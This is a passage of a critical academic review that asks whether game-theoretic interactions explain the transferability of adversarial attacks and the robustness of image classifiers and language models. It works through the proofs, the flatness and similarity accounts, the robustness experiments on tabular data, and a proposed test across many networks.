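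Researchers have invented many ways to improve transfer, mostly by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues argue that twelve of them work by reducing interactions, which they consider the "essential reason" for better transfer. The strength of the argument differs between methods:

| Method | What the attacker changes | Case for smaller interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Averages gradients over past steps | Proof for a simplified version |
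| Linear backpropagation | Ignores activation functions when computing gradients | Proof for two classes |
| Robust source | Uses an adversarially trained network | Proof |
| Patch-wise | Passes excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels | Proof for two classes, with extra assumptions |
| Intrinsic adversarial | Adjusts the source network before attacking it | Proof for one step |
| Reverse adversarial perturbation | Looks for a flat region of high loss | Proof |
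| Intermediate level | Pushes a network's inner features further in one direction | Proof |
| Variance-reduced | Averages gradients over noisy copies | Proof for one step, with an extra assumption |
| Skip gradient | Favours gradients through shortcut connections | Analogy with dropout |
| Ghost networks | Randomly drops units and reweights shortcuts | Analogy with two other methods |
| Feature distribution | Attacks small classifiers built on inner features | Informal argument |
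| Feature importance | Disrupts features that matter across masked copies | Argument from the order of interactions |

The proofs share four assumptions:

- The loss is cross-entropy.
- A second-order expansion, which keeps only the slope and curvature of the loss at the original image, describes the loss well enough.
- The perturbation doesn't significantly change the activation states, which determine whether each unit in the network is on or off.
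- The attack has no clipping, which enforces the bound, and no sign step, which makes PGD move every pixel by the same amount.

The first assumption is harmless, but the second is doubtful for successful attacks. If a two-category classifier assigns 99% probability to the right answer and an attack shifts the difference between the two scores by 10, the cross-entropy rises by 5.4, whereas the second-order expansion predicts a rise of 0.6.

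Zhang and colleagues ignore clipping and the sign step because, they argue, nearly all attacks use both, so neither can explain the differences between methods. But these operations may affect some methods more than others. In the experiments, a pixel can reach the perturbation bound after 8 of the 100 steps, and clipping then affects every later change the attack makes to that pixel. The patch-wise method depends on the bound, since it redistributes whatever exceeds it.

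The explanation still requires that smaller interactions lead to better transfer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be derived from the source network alone, because transfer depends on how the target network differs from the source. They assume that different networks use some of the same features to recognise a category, but often differ in which category they rank second.

If the source network classifies a picture as a cat with high confidence and ranks "dog" a clear second, the attack pushes towards "dog", and part of that push doesn't help against a target network that ranks "horse" second. If the source rates several wrong categories about equally, the attack mainly lowers the score for "cat", which should work on both networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues' finding about adversarially trained networks fits this account, because more of the groups in those networks' perturbations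 mainly lower the correct category's score.

Zhang and colleagues prove, under a further assumption, that more balanced scores among the wrong categories also make the interactions smaller. Balanced scores would then produce both small interactions and good transfer, which would explain why the two go together. This undermines the stronger claim that small interactions cause transfer, because they could just be a sign that a perturbation will transfer.

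### Interaction as curvature

The second-order expansion turns interactions into a familiar quantity. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the original image and $H$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The expansion is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

and the interaction between parts $i$ and $j$ becomes $\delta_i H_{ij}\delta_j$. The gradient has dropped out, because each part contributes to that term independently of the others.

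For example, let

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The curvature term adds 3 to the loss when both parts are present and 1 when only one is, so the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The general formula counts the pair in both orders, which gives a total of 2. Zhang and colleagues also add, by convention, an interaction of each part with itself, $\delta_i H_{ii}\delta_i$, which is 2 for each part here. This brings the total to $\delta^{\top}H\delta = 6$.

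That total is the second derivative of the loss as the attacker scales the perturbation up from zero, so it measures how strongly the loss curves upwards along the way. But the convention accounts for 4 of the 6, and it can change the sign. For $\delta = (1,-1)$, the two parts interact negatively and the cross terms add up to −2, while $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ is +2.

The proofs and the measurements concern different totals. The proofs concern $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which can't be negative under their assumptions. The measured average interaction includes only pairs of different parts of the perturbation, and it was −0.012 for the skip gradient method on ResNet-34.

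If the players are single pixel values, the convention may hardly matter. An image has far more pairs than pixels, and Wang and colleagues found that the self-interaction terms in their derivation were tiny compared with the sums over all pixels. But the experiments use 256 cells as players, so interactions among the hundreds of pixel values in a cell count as the cell's interaction with itself. Wang and colleagues also observe that neighbouring parts interact most strongly, so the average over cells may leave out many of the strongest interactions. In the small example, merging the two parts into one cell would leave no pairs, although the curvature would still be 6.

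The expansion does make it clear why many-step attacks produce larger interactions. The matrix $H$ has a curvature of 3 in the direction $(1,1)$ and of 1 in the direction $(1,-1)$. A single step of size 0.5 multiplies the gradient's components in both directions by 0.5. Many tiny steps with the same total size multiply them by

$$\frac{e^{0.5\times 3}-1}{3} \approx 1.16 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{0.5\times 1}-1}{1} \approx 0.65$$

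Each step makes the gradient steeper where the loss curves most, so later steps turn increasingly in that direction.

The assumption about activation states causes a more serious mismatch. The networks in these experiments are piecewise linear, so if no unit switches on or off, their raw scores are linear functions of the image. All the curvature then comes from cross-entropy. If $p_k$ is the probability of category $k$ on the original image and $u_k$ is the change in its score, the assumptions imply that

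$$\delta^{\top}H\delta = \sum_k p_k u_k^2 - \Bigl(\sum_k p_k u_k\Bigr)^2$$

This is the variance of the score changes, weighted by the probabilities. It says nothing about patterns inside the network.

Wang and colleagues measured interactions in the margin, not in the cross-entropy. With fixed activation states, the margin has no interactions except where the highest-scoring wrong category changes. The average interactions of 0.4 to 0.9 that they measured for PGD must therefore come from such changes or from units switching on and off, which the proofs exclude by assumption. The theorems may be correct and still not explain the interactions in those experiments.

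### Flatness, smoothness and similarity

Many researchers instead explain transfer by the flatness of the loss around an adversarial example. If the loss stays high throughout the example's neighbourhood, the example may still work on a different network whose loss surface is slightly shifted. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) reports experiments in which examples in flatter regions transferred better, but notes that the link lacked a theoretical analysis.

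*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared several attacks on Inception-v3 to measure how the loss around each adversarial example relates to transfer. The correlation with transfer was −1 for the variation of the loss and −0.87 for its slope. The perfect correlation probably reflects a small number of attacks, so this evidence is not much stronger than the evidence for interactions.

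Under the second-order expansion, the interaction and flatness explanations use the same matrix $H$. Interaction measures the curvature along the line from the original image to the adversarial example, while flatness concerns all directions around the adversarial example. One of the twelve methods, the reverse adversarial perturbation, explicitly searches for flat regions, so a proof that it also reduces interactions doesn't favour either explanation.

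Second derivatives reveal almost nothing about the raw scores of a piecewise linear network. Interactions can capture effects that second derivatives miss, because removing a whole cell of the perturbation can switch units on or off. Flatness measures that sample the loss at a distance can also detect these switches.

A perturbation may transfer well to one target model and badly to another, so a property of the source model alone can't fully explain transfer. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a bound on the loss an adversarial example causes in the target. The bound depends on the example's success against the source models, how flat their loss is around it, and how much source and target differ, so flatness helps only if that difference is controlled.

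*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) measured the similarity directly by comparing the gradients of source and target on the same images. For every pair of networks, more similar gradients went with lower accuracy of the target under the transferred attack. But when a source was trained past its best point, transfer often declined while the gradients stayed about as similar, so something else must also matter. The study suggests that this other factor is smoothness, meaning how slowly the loss and its gradient change around an image.

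*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compares how different training methods affect a source model's smoothness and its similarity to other networks, then combines methods with complementary strengths. Attacks transferred better from the resulting models. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (2024) applies the same reasoning to image generators, using a bound that guarantees more transfer from smoother source models.

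Similarity between source and target could explain why DenseNet-121 was a better source than ResNet-34 despite its larger interactions, since a measure taken on the source alone doesn't capture how much the target resembles it. Within one source, interaction might still help predict transfer beyond what flatness predicts. Testing this would require comparing perturbations of the same image that have the same length, do the same damage to the source and are equally flat, but differ in their interactions. Researchers could also vary the size of the cells, which changes the average interaction but not $\delta^{\top}H\delta$. If the average predicted transfer better than curvature did at some cell sizes, the division into cells would be contributing to the prediction.

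### Benchmarks and borrowed theory

Large comparisons of transfer attacks have appeared since the first paper. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) implements more than thirty attacks, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) implement ten in *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) sorts transfer attacks into six classes. The interaction penalty belongs to the class of attacks with a new objective function.

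Benchmarks like these matter because papers on transfer often use different sources, targets and numbers of steps. They show which attacks succeed more often under equal conditions, but success rates alone can't explain the differences. Explaining them would require a benchmark that also reports each attack's average interaction and flatness. Comparing thirty attacks this way would be a much stricter test of the hypothesis than comparing different settings of one attack.

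Other researchers have meanwhile used the hypothesis as a premise. In *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024) attack models that match pictures with captions. Their method computes each gradient at a blend of three images: the original, the previous adversarial example and the current one. An earlier attack, SGA, uses only the current one. Jia and colleagues derive a formula for the average interaction in each attack and find that it is smaller in theirs. They infer that their attack will transfer better, treating the link between interaction and transfer as already confirmed.

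The printed formula contains a slip. After one step, it makes the interaction of the new attack four times that of SGA, although both attacks take the same first step. Counting the steps consistently for both attacks gives, after $t$ steps,

$$A t^2 + B\,t(t-1)\bigl[\beta(t-2)+\gamma t\bigr] \quad\text{for the new attack, and}\quad A t^2 + B\,t^2(t-1) \quad\text{for SGA}$$

Here β and γ are the weights of the previous and current adversarial examples in the blend, and $A$ and $B$ are averages that depend on the gradient and the Hessian. The conclusion still holds after the correction as long as the original image has some weight in the blend and $B$ is positive. Wang and colleagues argue that $B$ is usually positive.

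The new attack transfers better in the experiments, but the blending could have helped for another reason, such as smoother gradients. A comparison of six kinds of blend, which differ in how they rank the three images by weight, is more informative. The corrected formula predicts the smallest interactions when the original image has the most weight and the current adversarial example the least, and that blend transferred best. It predicts the largest interactions when the current example has the most weight and the original the least. The blend that transferred worst also gave the original the least weight, but gave the most to the previous example. This close but imperfect match indirectly supports the hypothesis, and measuring the interactions of all six blends would test it directly.

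## Whether interactions predict robustness across models and datasets

The interaction account involves three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The descriptive claim is that attacks change the interactions in an image in a characteristic way. The causal claim is that training a network to rely on different orders of interaction changes its robustness. The predictive claim is that an analyst could rank unfamiliar networks by robustness before anyone attacks them, by measuring their interactions on clean images alone.

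Most of the published evidence is descriptive. The main test of the causal claim uses small networks and two tabular datasets. No study appears to have attacked a large set of networks to test whether interactions predict robustness.

### Attacks on convolutional networks and transformers

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, partly replicated Ren and colleagues' finding that attacks mainly change high-order interactions. They attacked fifty ImageNet photographs using an iterative method similar to PGD, with perturbations bounded by 16/255. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, and two vision transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Ti, which split an image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others.

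They plotted the distribution of $\Delta v(i,j,S)$ over pairs, contexts and images rather than reporting only averages. In ResNet-18, the attack made interactions of orders from about $0.8n$ to $n$ strongly negative. In Swin-T the shift was slight, and positive and negative values stayed almost balanced from the middle orders upwards. AlexNet behaved like ResNet-18, and DeiT-Ti much like Swin-T. The original finding therefore seems to hold for convolutional networks when tested outside Zhang's group, but only weakly for transformers.

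Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that the smaller shift may explain why Swin-T is more robust. To compare the two networks, they attacked 1,000 images that each had classified correctly.

| Bound | ResNet-18 fooled | Swin-T fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 65.2% | 54.5% |
| 0.5/255 | 92.4% | 76.7% |
| 1/255 | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| 2/255 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 100% |

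Swin-T is more robust only at very small perturbation bounds. At 16/255, where the researchers measured interactions, the attack fooled both networks every time, yet their interactions changed very differently. The size of the change may still reflect how easily each network fails at smaller bounds. But with only two networks, any other difference between them could explain the result just as well.

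A prediction would have to rely on clean images, where these networks were harder to tell apart. The median interactions of ResNet-18 and Swin-T were similar, and the average absolute strength followed the same pattern in all four networks, high at low and high orders and low at middle orders. The clearest difference was at order 0, where the middle half of the values was entirely positive for Swin-T but included negative values for ResNet-18. This difference might be worth testing as a predictor on more networks.

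The study also looked at photographs that the networks misclassified because of fog. Fog strengthened high-order interactions moderately and weakened low-order ones. PGD optimises a perturbation for the whole image, but fog involves no such optimisation, so optimisation can't be the only reason why high-order interactions change. The fog result also shows that a change in high-order interactions is not specific to attacks.

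A rule that holds for one architecture may fail for another. Adversarial images with larger high-order interactions transferred better to other networks when they were generated on ResNet-18, but worse when they were generated on Swin-T.

### A similar profile in most networks

Deng and colleagues found a U-shaped profile in many kinds of network, with weak interactions at the middle orders. This profile had appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and remained stable afterwards.

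Their explanation is that training has more difficulty strengthening interactions that occur in many different contexts. They derive the strength of the training signal at order $m$ as

$$F^{(m)} \propto \frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}\binom{n-2}{m}^{-1/2}$$

The first factor is the weight of an interaction of order $m$ in the output. The second comes from averaging over all contexts of size $m$. If training pushes the interaction in a random direction in each context, the pushes cancel more when there are more contexts, and the middle orders have the most contexts.

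The proof assumes that the pushes in different contexts are independent, but contexts that each contain half of the image overlap heavily. With 256 cells, the formula makes the signal at the middle order about $10^{38}$ times weaker than at order 0, which can't describe a real network. Deng and colleagues therefore replace $n$ with a much smaller number, because they argue that a network's internal features are redundant. With $n=10$, for instance, the signal at order 4 is 7% of the signal at order 0. The resulting curves match the measured profiles well, but they chose the number to improve the match, so this is weaker support than it seems.

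Li, Wang and colleagues at Westlake University independently found the same profile (*MogaNet*, 2022). Middle orders were weak in convolutional networks and transformers on ImageNet, even in a network whose filters cover 51 by 51 positions. The architecture they designed to strengthen middle orders reached high accuracy with relatively few parameters. They also attribute the robustness of DeiT, a vision transformer, to its strong low-order interactions, but did not test this by attacking it. Elsewhere they call middle orders "more robust", which conflicts with Deng and colleagues' results under attack.

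The same group found exceptions to the U shape. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that predict the properties of molecules and physical systems from graphs of connected nodes. A network called EGNN had its strongest interactions between $0.5n$ and $0.8n$ after training on one collection of molecules, and between $0.7n$ and $0.9n$ on a simulated physical system. The researchers deleted absent nodes instead of replacing them with averages, so the measurements are not strictly comparable, but the middle is clearly not always weak.

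Wu and colleagues also report that the profile of a trained convolutional network seldom differs much from that of the same network with random parameters. If this is generally true, it is a serious problem for the predictive claim. Adversarial training can raise the robust accuracy of one architecture from almost zero to about 50%, so a profile that training barely changes could predict robustness only through small differences that are not visible in a chart of the typical U shape.

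### Training for chosen orders

To test the causal claim, Deng and colleagues added terms to the training loss that encourage or suppress interactions in a chosen range of orders. Both terms use the network's raw scores with a fraction $r_1$ of the inputs visible and with a larger fraction $r_2$ visible. In terms of the masking curve $V$, the average difference is

$$\Delta u(r_1,r_2) = V(r_2n) - \frac{r_2}{r_1}\,V(r_1n)$$

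The factor $r_2/r_1$ removes what the inputs contribute individually. If a fully masked input scores 0 and every visible input adds the same amount, then making 50% more of them visible raises the score by 50%, so the difference is zero. In the three-player game, with $r_1=\tfrac23$ and $r_2=1$, the difference is $3 - 1.5\times\tfrac13 = 2.5$, of which order 0 contributes 1/6 and order 1 contributes 7/3.

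The difference also includes orders below $r_1n$, because the weight of each order rises linearly until about $r_1n$, then falls to zero near $r_2n$. For example, with $r_1=0.6$ and $r_2=1$, order $0.3n$ has half the maximum weight. In practice, though, the terms mostly affected orders in the intended range.

The encouraging term, $L^+$, converts the differences for all categories into probabilities and penalises the network if they don't identify the correct category. The suppressing term, $L^-$, rewards the network if these probabilities are spread evenly, so that the difference reveals nothing about the category. The full training loss is

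$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda_1 L^+(r_1,r_2) + \lambda_2 L^-(r_1',r_2')$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each term. If $r_1=0$, the researchers subtract the score of the fully masked input instead.

The method controls the profile well. It produced image networks with a peak at low, middle or high orders, and one with two peaks. Clean accuracy hardly changed. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, the 2021 paper in which the group introduced the method, reports that four versions of AlexNet reached between 86.65% and 88.68% on CIFAR-10. A test of robustness needs networks like these, with the same architecture, similar accuracy and different profiles, but neither paper reports attacking them.

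### The robustness experiment

Deng and colleagues attacked networks trained on two tabular datasets. Census has 12 columns about a person, from which the network predicts whether the person's income exceeds a threshold. Commercial has 10 columns about a segment of television news, from which the network predicts whether the segment is an advertisement. The networks, MLP-5 and MLP-8, have five and eight fully connected layers. The attacks used PGD with a step size of 0.01, with 100 steps and a bound of 0.6 on Census, and 50 steps and a bound of 0.2 on Commercial. The table gives accuracy under attack.

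| Network | Census, MLP-5 | Census, MLP-8 | Commercial, MLP-5 | Commercial, MLP-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40% | 44.65% | 29.76% | 28.86% |
| Normal | 38.22% | 39.33% | 27.01% | 25.92% |
| Mid-order | 15.93% | 18.10% | 23.70% | 22.55% |
| High-order | 7.31% | 2.02% | 22.00% | 20.58% |

The networks rank the same way in all four columns, which is unlikely to be chance. On Census, the difference between normal and high-order networks is very large. Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions largely support robustness and that vulnerability comes mainly from high-order ones.

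The numbers support a weaker conclusion. On Commercial, low-order networks beat normal ones by less than three percentage points, and the researchers give a single figure for each network without indicating how much it would vary if they repeated the training. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so a program that always gave the more common one would be right at least half the time under any attack, which is better than every network in the table. The experiment therefore compares networks that have all failed to different degrees, and attacks with smaller bounds would be more informative.

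If high-order interactions were the main source of vulnerability, the mid-order networks should be more robust than normal networks. Their high-order interactions are weaker, whereas interaction strength in normal networks rises again at high orders. The 2021 paper also notes that high-order interactions are stronger in networks for these tabular datasets than in image classifiers. Yet the mid-order networks' accuracy on Census is more than 20 points lower than that of the normal networks.

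Deng and colleagues correctly describe both mid-order and normal networks as lying between the extremes, but this description leaves out the difference between them. They could reply that normal networks also have strong low-order interactions, which protect them. That would fit the ranking, but it would mean that robustness depends on how much a network relies on low-order interactions, not on how much it avoids high-order ones.

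The 2025 paper also adds no new robustness data. All sixteen accuracies already appear in the 2021 paper, which describes different training settings:

| Network | Settings in the 2021 paper | Settings in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order | Encourage 0 to $0.5n$ and suppress $0.6n$ to $n$, both with weight 10 | Suppress $0.7n$ to $n$, weight 1 |
| Mid-order | Encourage $0.3n$ to $0.7n$, weight 10 | Encourage $0.3n$ to $0.7n$, weight 1 |
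| High-order | Encourage $0.6n$ to $n$ and suppress 0 to $0.5n$, both with weight 1 | Suppress 0 to $0.5n$, weight 1 |

The earlier description is probably correct, since it refers specifically to the robustness experiment. If so, the extra terms were ten times as strong for the low-order and mid-order networks as for the high-order ones, so the networks differ in more than their preferred order. The 2021 paper also makes a more cautious claim, that the order of interactions "does not fully determine the adversarial robustness".

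### Another route from the loss to robustness

The added terms could change robustness for reasons other than interactions. Suppose two networks both score the correct category 0 when every input is masked and 5 when every input is visible. With 60% of the inputs visible, the first network's score is 3 and the second's is still 0. The term that encourages interactions of orders from $0.6n$ to $n$ uses the difference $V(n) - \tfrac53V(0.6n)$, which is 0 for the first network and 5 for the second.

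Training a high-order network therefore rewards the second kind of behaviour. The second network's score climbs by 5 points over the last 40% of the inputs, compared with 2 for the first network. A network whose score rises this steeply near the complete input may also have larger gradients there, so a small perturbation would lower the score more. This isn't certain, because masking replaces an input entirely, while an attack moves it slightly in a chosen direction. But it would explain why high-order networks are vulnerable without reference to complex patterns.

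The low-order networks were trained the opposite way. Under the 2021 settings, they had to classify correctly with half of the columns replaced by averages. Like dropout, this discourages a network from relying on any one column. The results of Tramèr and colleagues' attack on ME-Net had already suggested that learning from incomplete images gives a network some robustness.

The terms also seem to affect how closely a network fits its training data. Low-order versions of AlexNet ended training on CIFAR-10 with a loss of 0.093, compared with 0.004 for normal and high-order versions. The gap between training and test loss was 0.384 for low-order networks, 0.580 for normal ones and 0.761 for high-order ones. A network that fits the data less closely often has a smoother output, and that alone could make it harder to attack.

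Pre-training on masked images also changes a network in several ways at once. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, trained a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 to reconstruct hidden patches before training them to classify. This strengthened interactions of order roughly $0.05n$ to $0.5n$ in the transformer and $0.1n$ to $0.55n$ in the ResNet. Both networks also became better at classifying images with random patches missing.

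That result concerns occlusion rather than adversarial attack. Stronger middle-order interactions accompanied more robustness, whereas the mid-order networks of Deng and colleagues were less robust. The result also shows that the effect of any training with masks is hard to measure. Interactions depend on how a network responds to masked images, so training on such images can change the measurement even if the network treats complete images as before.

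Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring the gradients of the four kinds of network. They could then train a normal network with a direct penalty on its gradients until they were as small as the low-order network's. If the two networks were equally robust, changing the interactions would be unnecessary for that robustness. Researchers could also calculate every Harsanyi interaction, as the 2021 paper did for normal networks on these tables, to check whether the high-order networks use larger patterns.

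### Prompt sensitivity in language models

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether interactions predict robustness because it compares many models. The researchers tested 50 open language models on multiple-choice questions from ARC and MMLU. They kept each question and its options the same but made minor changes to the surrounding template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers".

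They used a variant of the Harsanyi interaction, so "order" here means the number of words in the interacting set. If an interaction has strength $I$ under one template and $I'$ under another, its relative change is

$$\frac{|I-I'|}{\tfrac12\,(|I|+|I'|)}$$

The relative change is 0 if nothing changes and 2 whenever the sign reverses. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.624 to 0.608, a relative change of 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, a relative change of 2. A model's score is the average relative change over all interactions that are at least moderately strong under one of the two templates.

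Scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Models with lower scores also tended to give the same answer under different templates. Scores were lower for larger models, models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and models given worked examples in the prompt. Models that use all their parameters for every word also scored lower than those that use only some.

Interactions among many words were the least stable, which seems to agree with the results on images. But some of this instability may come from the arithmetic, because adding and subtracting many model outputs amplifies errors most for large sets of words. Fine-tuning, model size and the other factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words and had little effect on those among many. The instability of large sets therefore differed little between consistent and inconsistent models.

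Unstable interactions among many words may have little effect on the model's answer if they offset one another. In their 2026 study of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues found that the first 1,000 or so steps mostly removed interactions among larger sets of words, and that the positive and negative effects of these interactions largely cancelled.

Changing a template is also different from attacking a model. Qin and colleagues chose five harmless templates in advance and averaged the results, whereas an attacker searches for the input that does the most damage. A model could be stable under all five templates and still fail on a sixth optimised against it. The researchers confirmed their main findings with paraphrases and reordered instructions, but those were not optimised attacks either.

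Calculating the score requires running the model on both templates, so it does not predict the effect of even harmless changes. The output is the sum of the interactions, so if the output changes, some interactions must change. A predictive version would measure interactions under one template and use them to estimate how often the answer changes under others.

### Where the evidence is missing

The next table sorts the main studies by what they tested. Zhang's group includes his co-authors at other universities.

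| Study | Networks and data | Attack or other change | Claim | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Five ImageNet classifiers; PointNet++ on 3D point clouds | PGD | Descriptive | Zhang's |
| Ma and Zhang | Networks that match pictures across cameras | Adversarial attacks | Descriptive | Outside |
| Sumiyasu and colleagues | Two convolutional networks and two transformers on ImageNet | Iterative attack similar to PGD | Descriptive | Outside |
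| Deng and colleagues | Two small networks on two tables | PGD | Causal | Zhang's |
| Qihan Ren and colleagues | Bayesian and ordinary networks on two tables | PGD | Causal, indirectly | Zhang's |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | A transformer and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs | Random masking, no attack | Causal, for occlusion only | Outside |
| Qin and colleagues | 50 language models on multiple-choice questions | Harmless template changes | Comparison of models, no forecast | Overlaps with Zhang's |

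The study of language models is not fully independent, since its corresponding author, Wen Shen, also co-wrote the paper by Deng and colleagues. Sorting the evidence from adversarial attacks by type of input shows how much is missing.

| Claim | Convolutional image networks | Vision transformers | Point clouds | Tables | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Several studies, two from outside | One outside study | One network | None | None |
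| Causal | None | None | None | Zhang's group only | None |
| Predictive | None | None | None | None | None |

No outside group appears to have repeated the robustness experiment on tabular data, and no one appears to have tested the causal claim with AutoAttack. The lack of published null results does not support the account, because few people seem to have tested it and unsuccessful replications often go unpublished.

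Computing time is not much of an obstacle. The 2021 paper's code is public, and its training runs of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 took less than an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card with either added term, compared with about half an hour without. Attacking low-order, normal, mid-order and high-order versions of that network with AutoAttack would fill one of the empty cells in a few days, even with several training runs of each.

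### A test that could settle the predictive claim

A convincing test would need many networks. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a rank correlation between interactions and robustness has to exceed about 0.65 with ten networks, but only about 0.28 with fifty. RobustBench provides many robust networks with published accuracies under AutoAttack, and researchers could add ordinary classifiers, vision transformers and networks trained for chosen orders of interaction.

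If half the networks in the collection had adversarial training and half did not, almost anything that differs between the two groups would correlate with robustness. The researchers should therefore also report how well interactions rank the networks within each group. Many leaderboard entries are variations on the same design, so the researchers should set aside whole families of networks for the final test and not use them to choose the predictor.

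The researchers would fix the grid, the baseline for masked cells, the output and the predictor's formula before looking at any robust accuracies in the final set. The predictor could be the share of absolute interaction strength above order $0.8n$ on clean images, or the share below $0.2n$, since the results on tabular data suggest that low orders may matter more. Using raw scores as the output would avoid interactions that arise only from the logarithm. Repeating the measurement with a second baseline, such as a blurred image, would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of baseline.

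The attacks should also include some that weren't used to develop the account. AutoAttack could provide the main measure of robustness. Three others would each test whether the ranking depends on how PGD makes perturbations: an attack that limits the total length of the perturbation, one that uses only the network's outputs, and one optimised to work on partly masked images. The bounds on the perturbations should be small enough that the networks don't all fail.

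Interactions would then have to compete with simpler predictors. One estimates the smallest bound at which an attack succeeds, by dividing the network's lead for the correct category by the size of the gradient:

$$\hat{\varepsilon}(x) = \min_{j\neq y}\;\frac{h_y(x)-h_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x h_y(x)-\nabla_x h_j(x)\|_1}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the gradient of the lead. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. For the invented classifier with 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and a score of 3, it is 3/100 = 0.03, below the bound of 0.05 at which the attack succeeded. Deep networks are not linear, so a second predictor should measure how much the gradient changes within a small distance of the image. Clean accuracy and the slope of the masking curve near the complete image should also be included as competing predictors.

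The gradient-based estimate needs only one gradient for each wrong category. Measuring interactions at 13 orders with the group's usual sampling takes about a million runs of the network per image, while AutoAttack tests robustness directly with several thousand. Interactions would therefore be a poor shortcut for measuring robustness, and would be useful only if they explained why some networks are more robust than others.

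To add to what gradient size and curvature already predict about robustness, interactions would have to improve the ranking of unseen networks when added to a model that includes both measures. An improvement within architectures and under attacks other than PGD would be strong evidence that the order of interactions captures something about robustness that the simpler measures miss. If interactions only matched gradient size and curvature, the interaction profile would be a more computationally demanding way to measure how sharply a network's output changes near an image.
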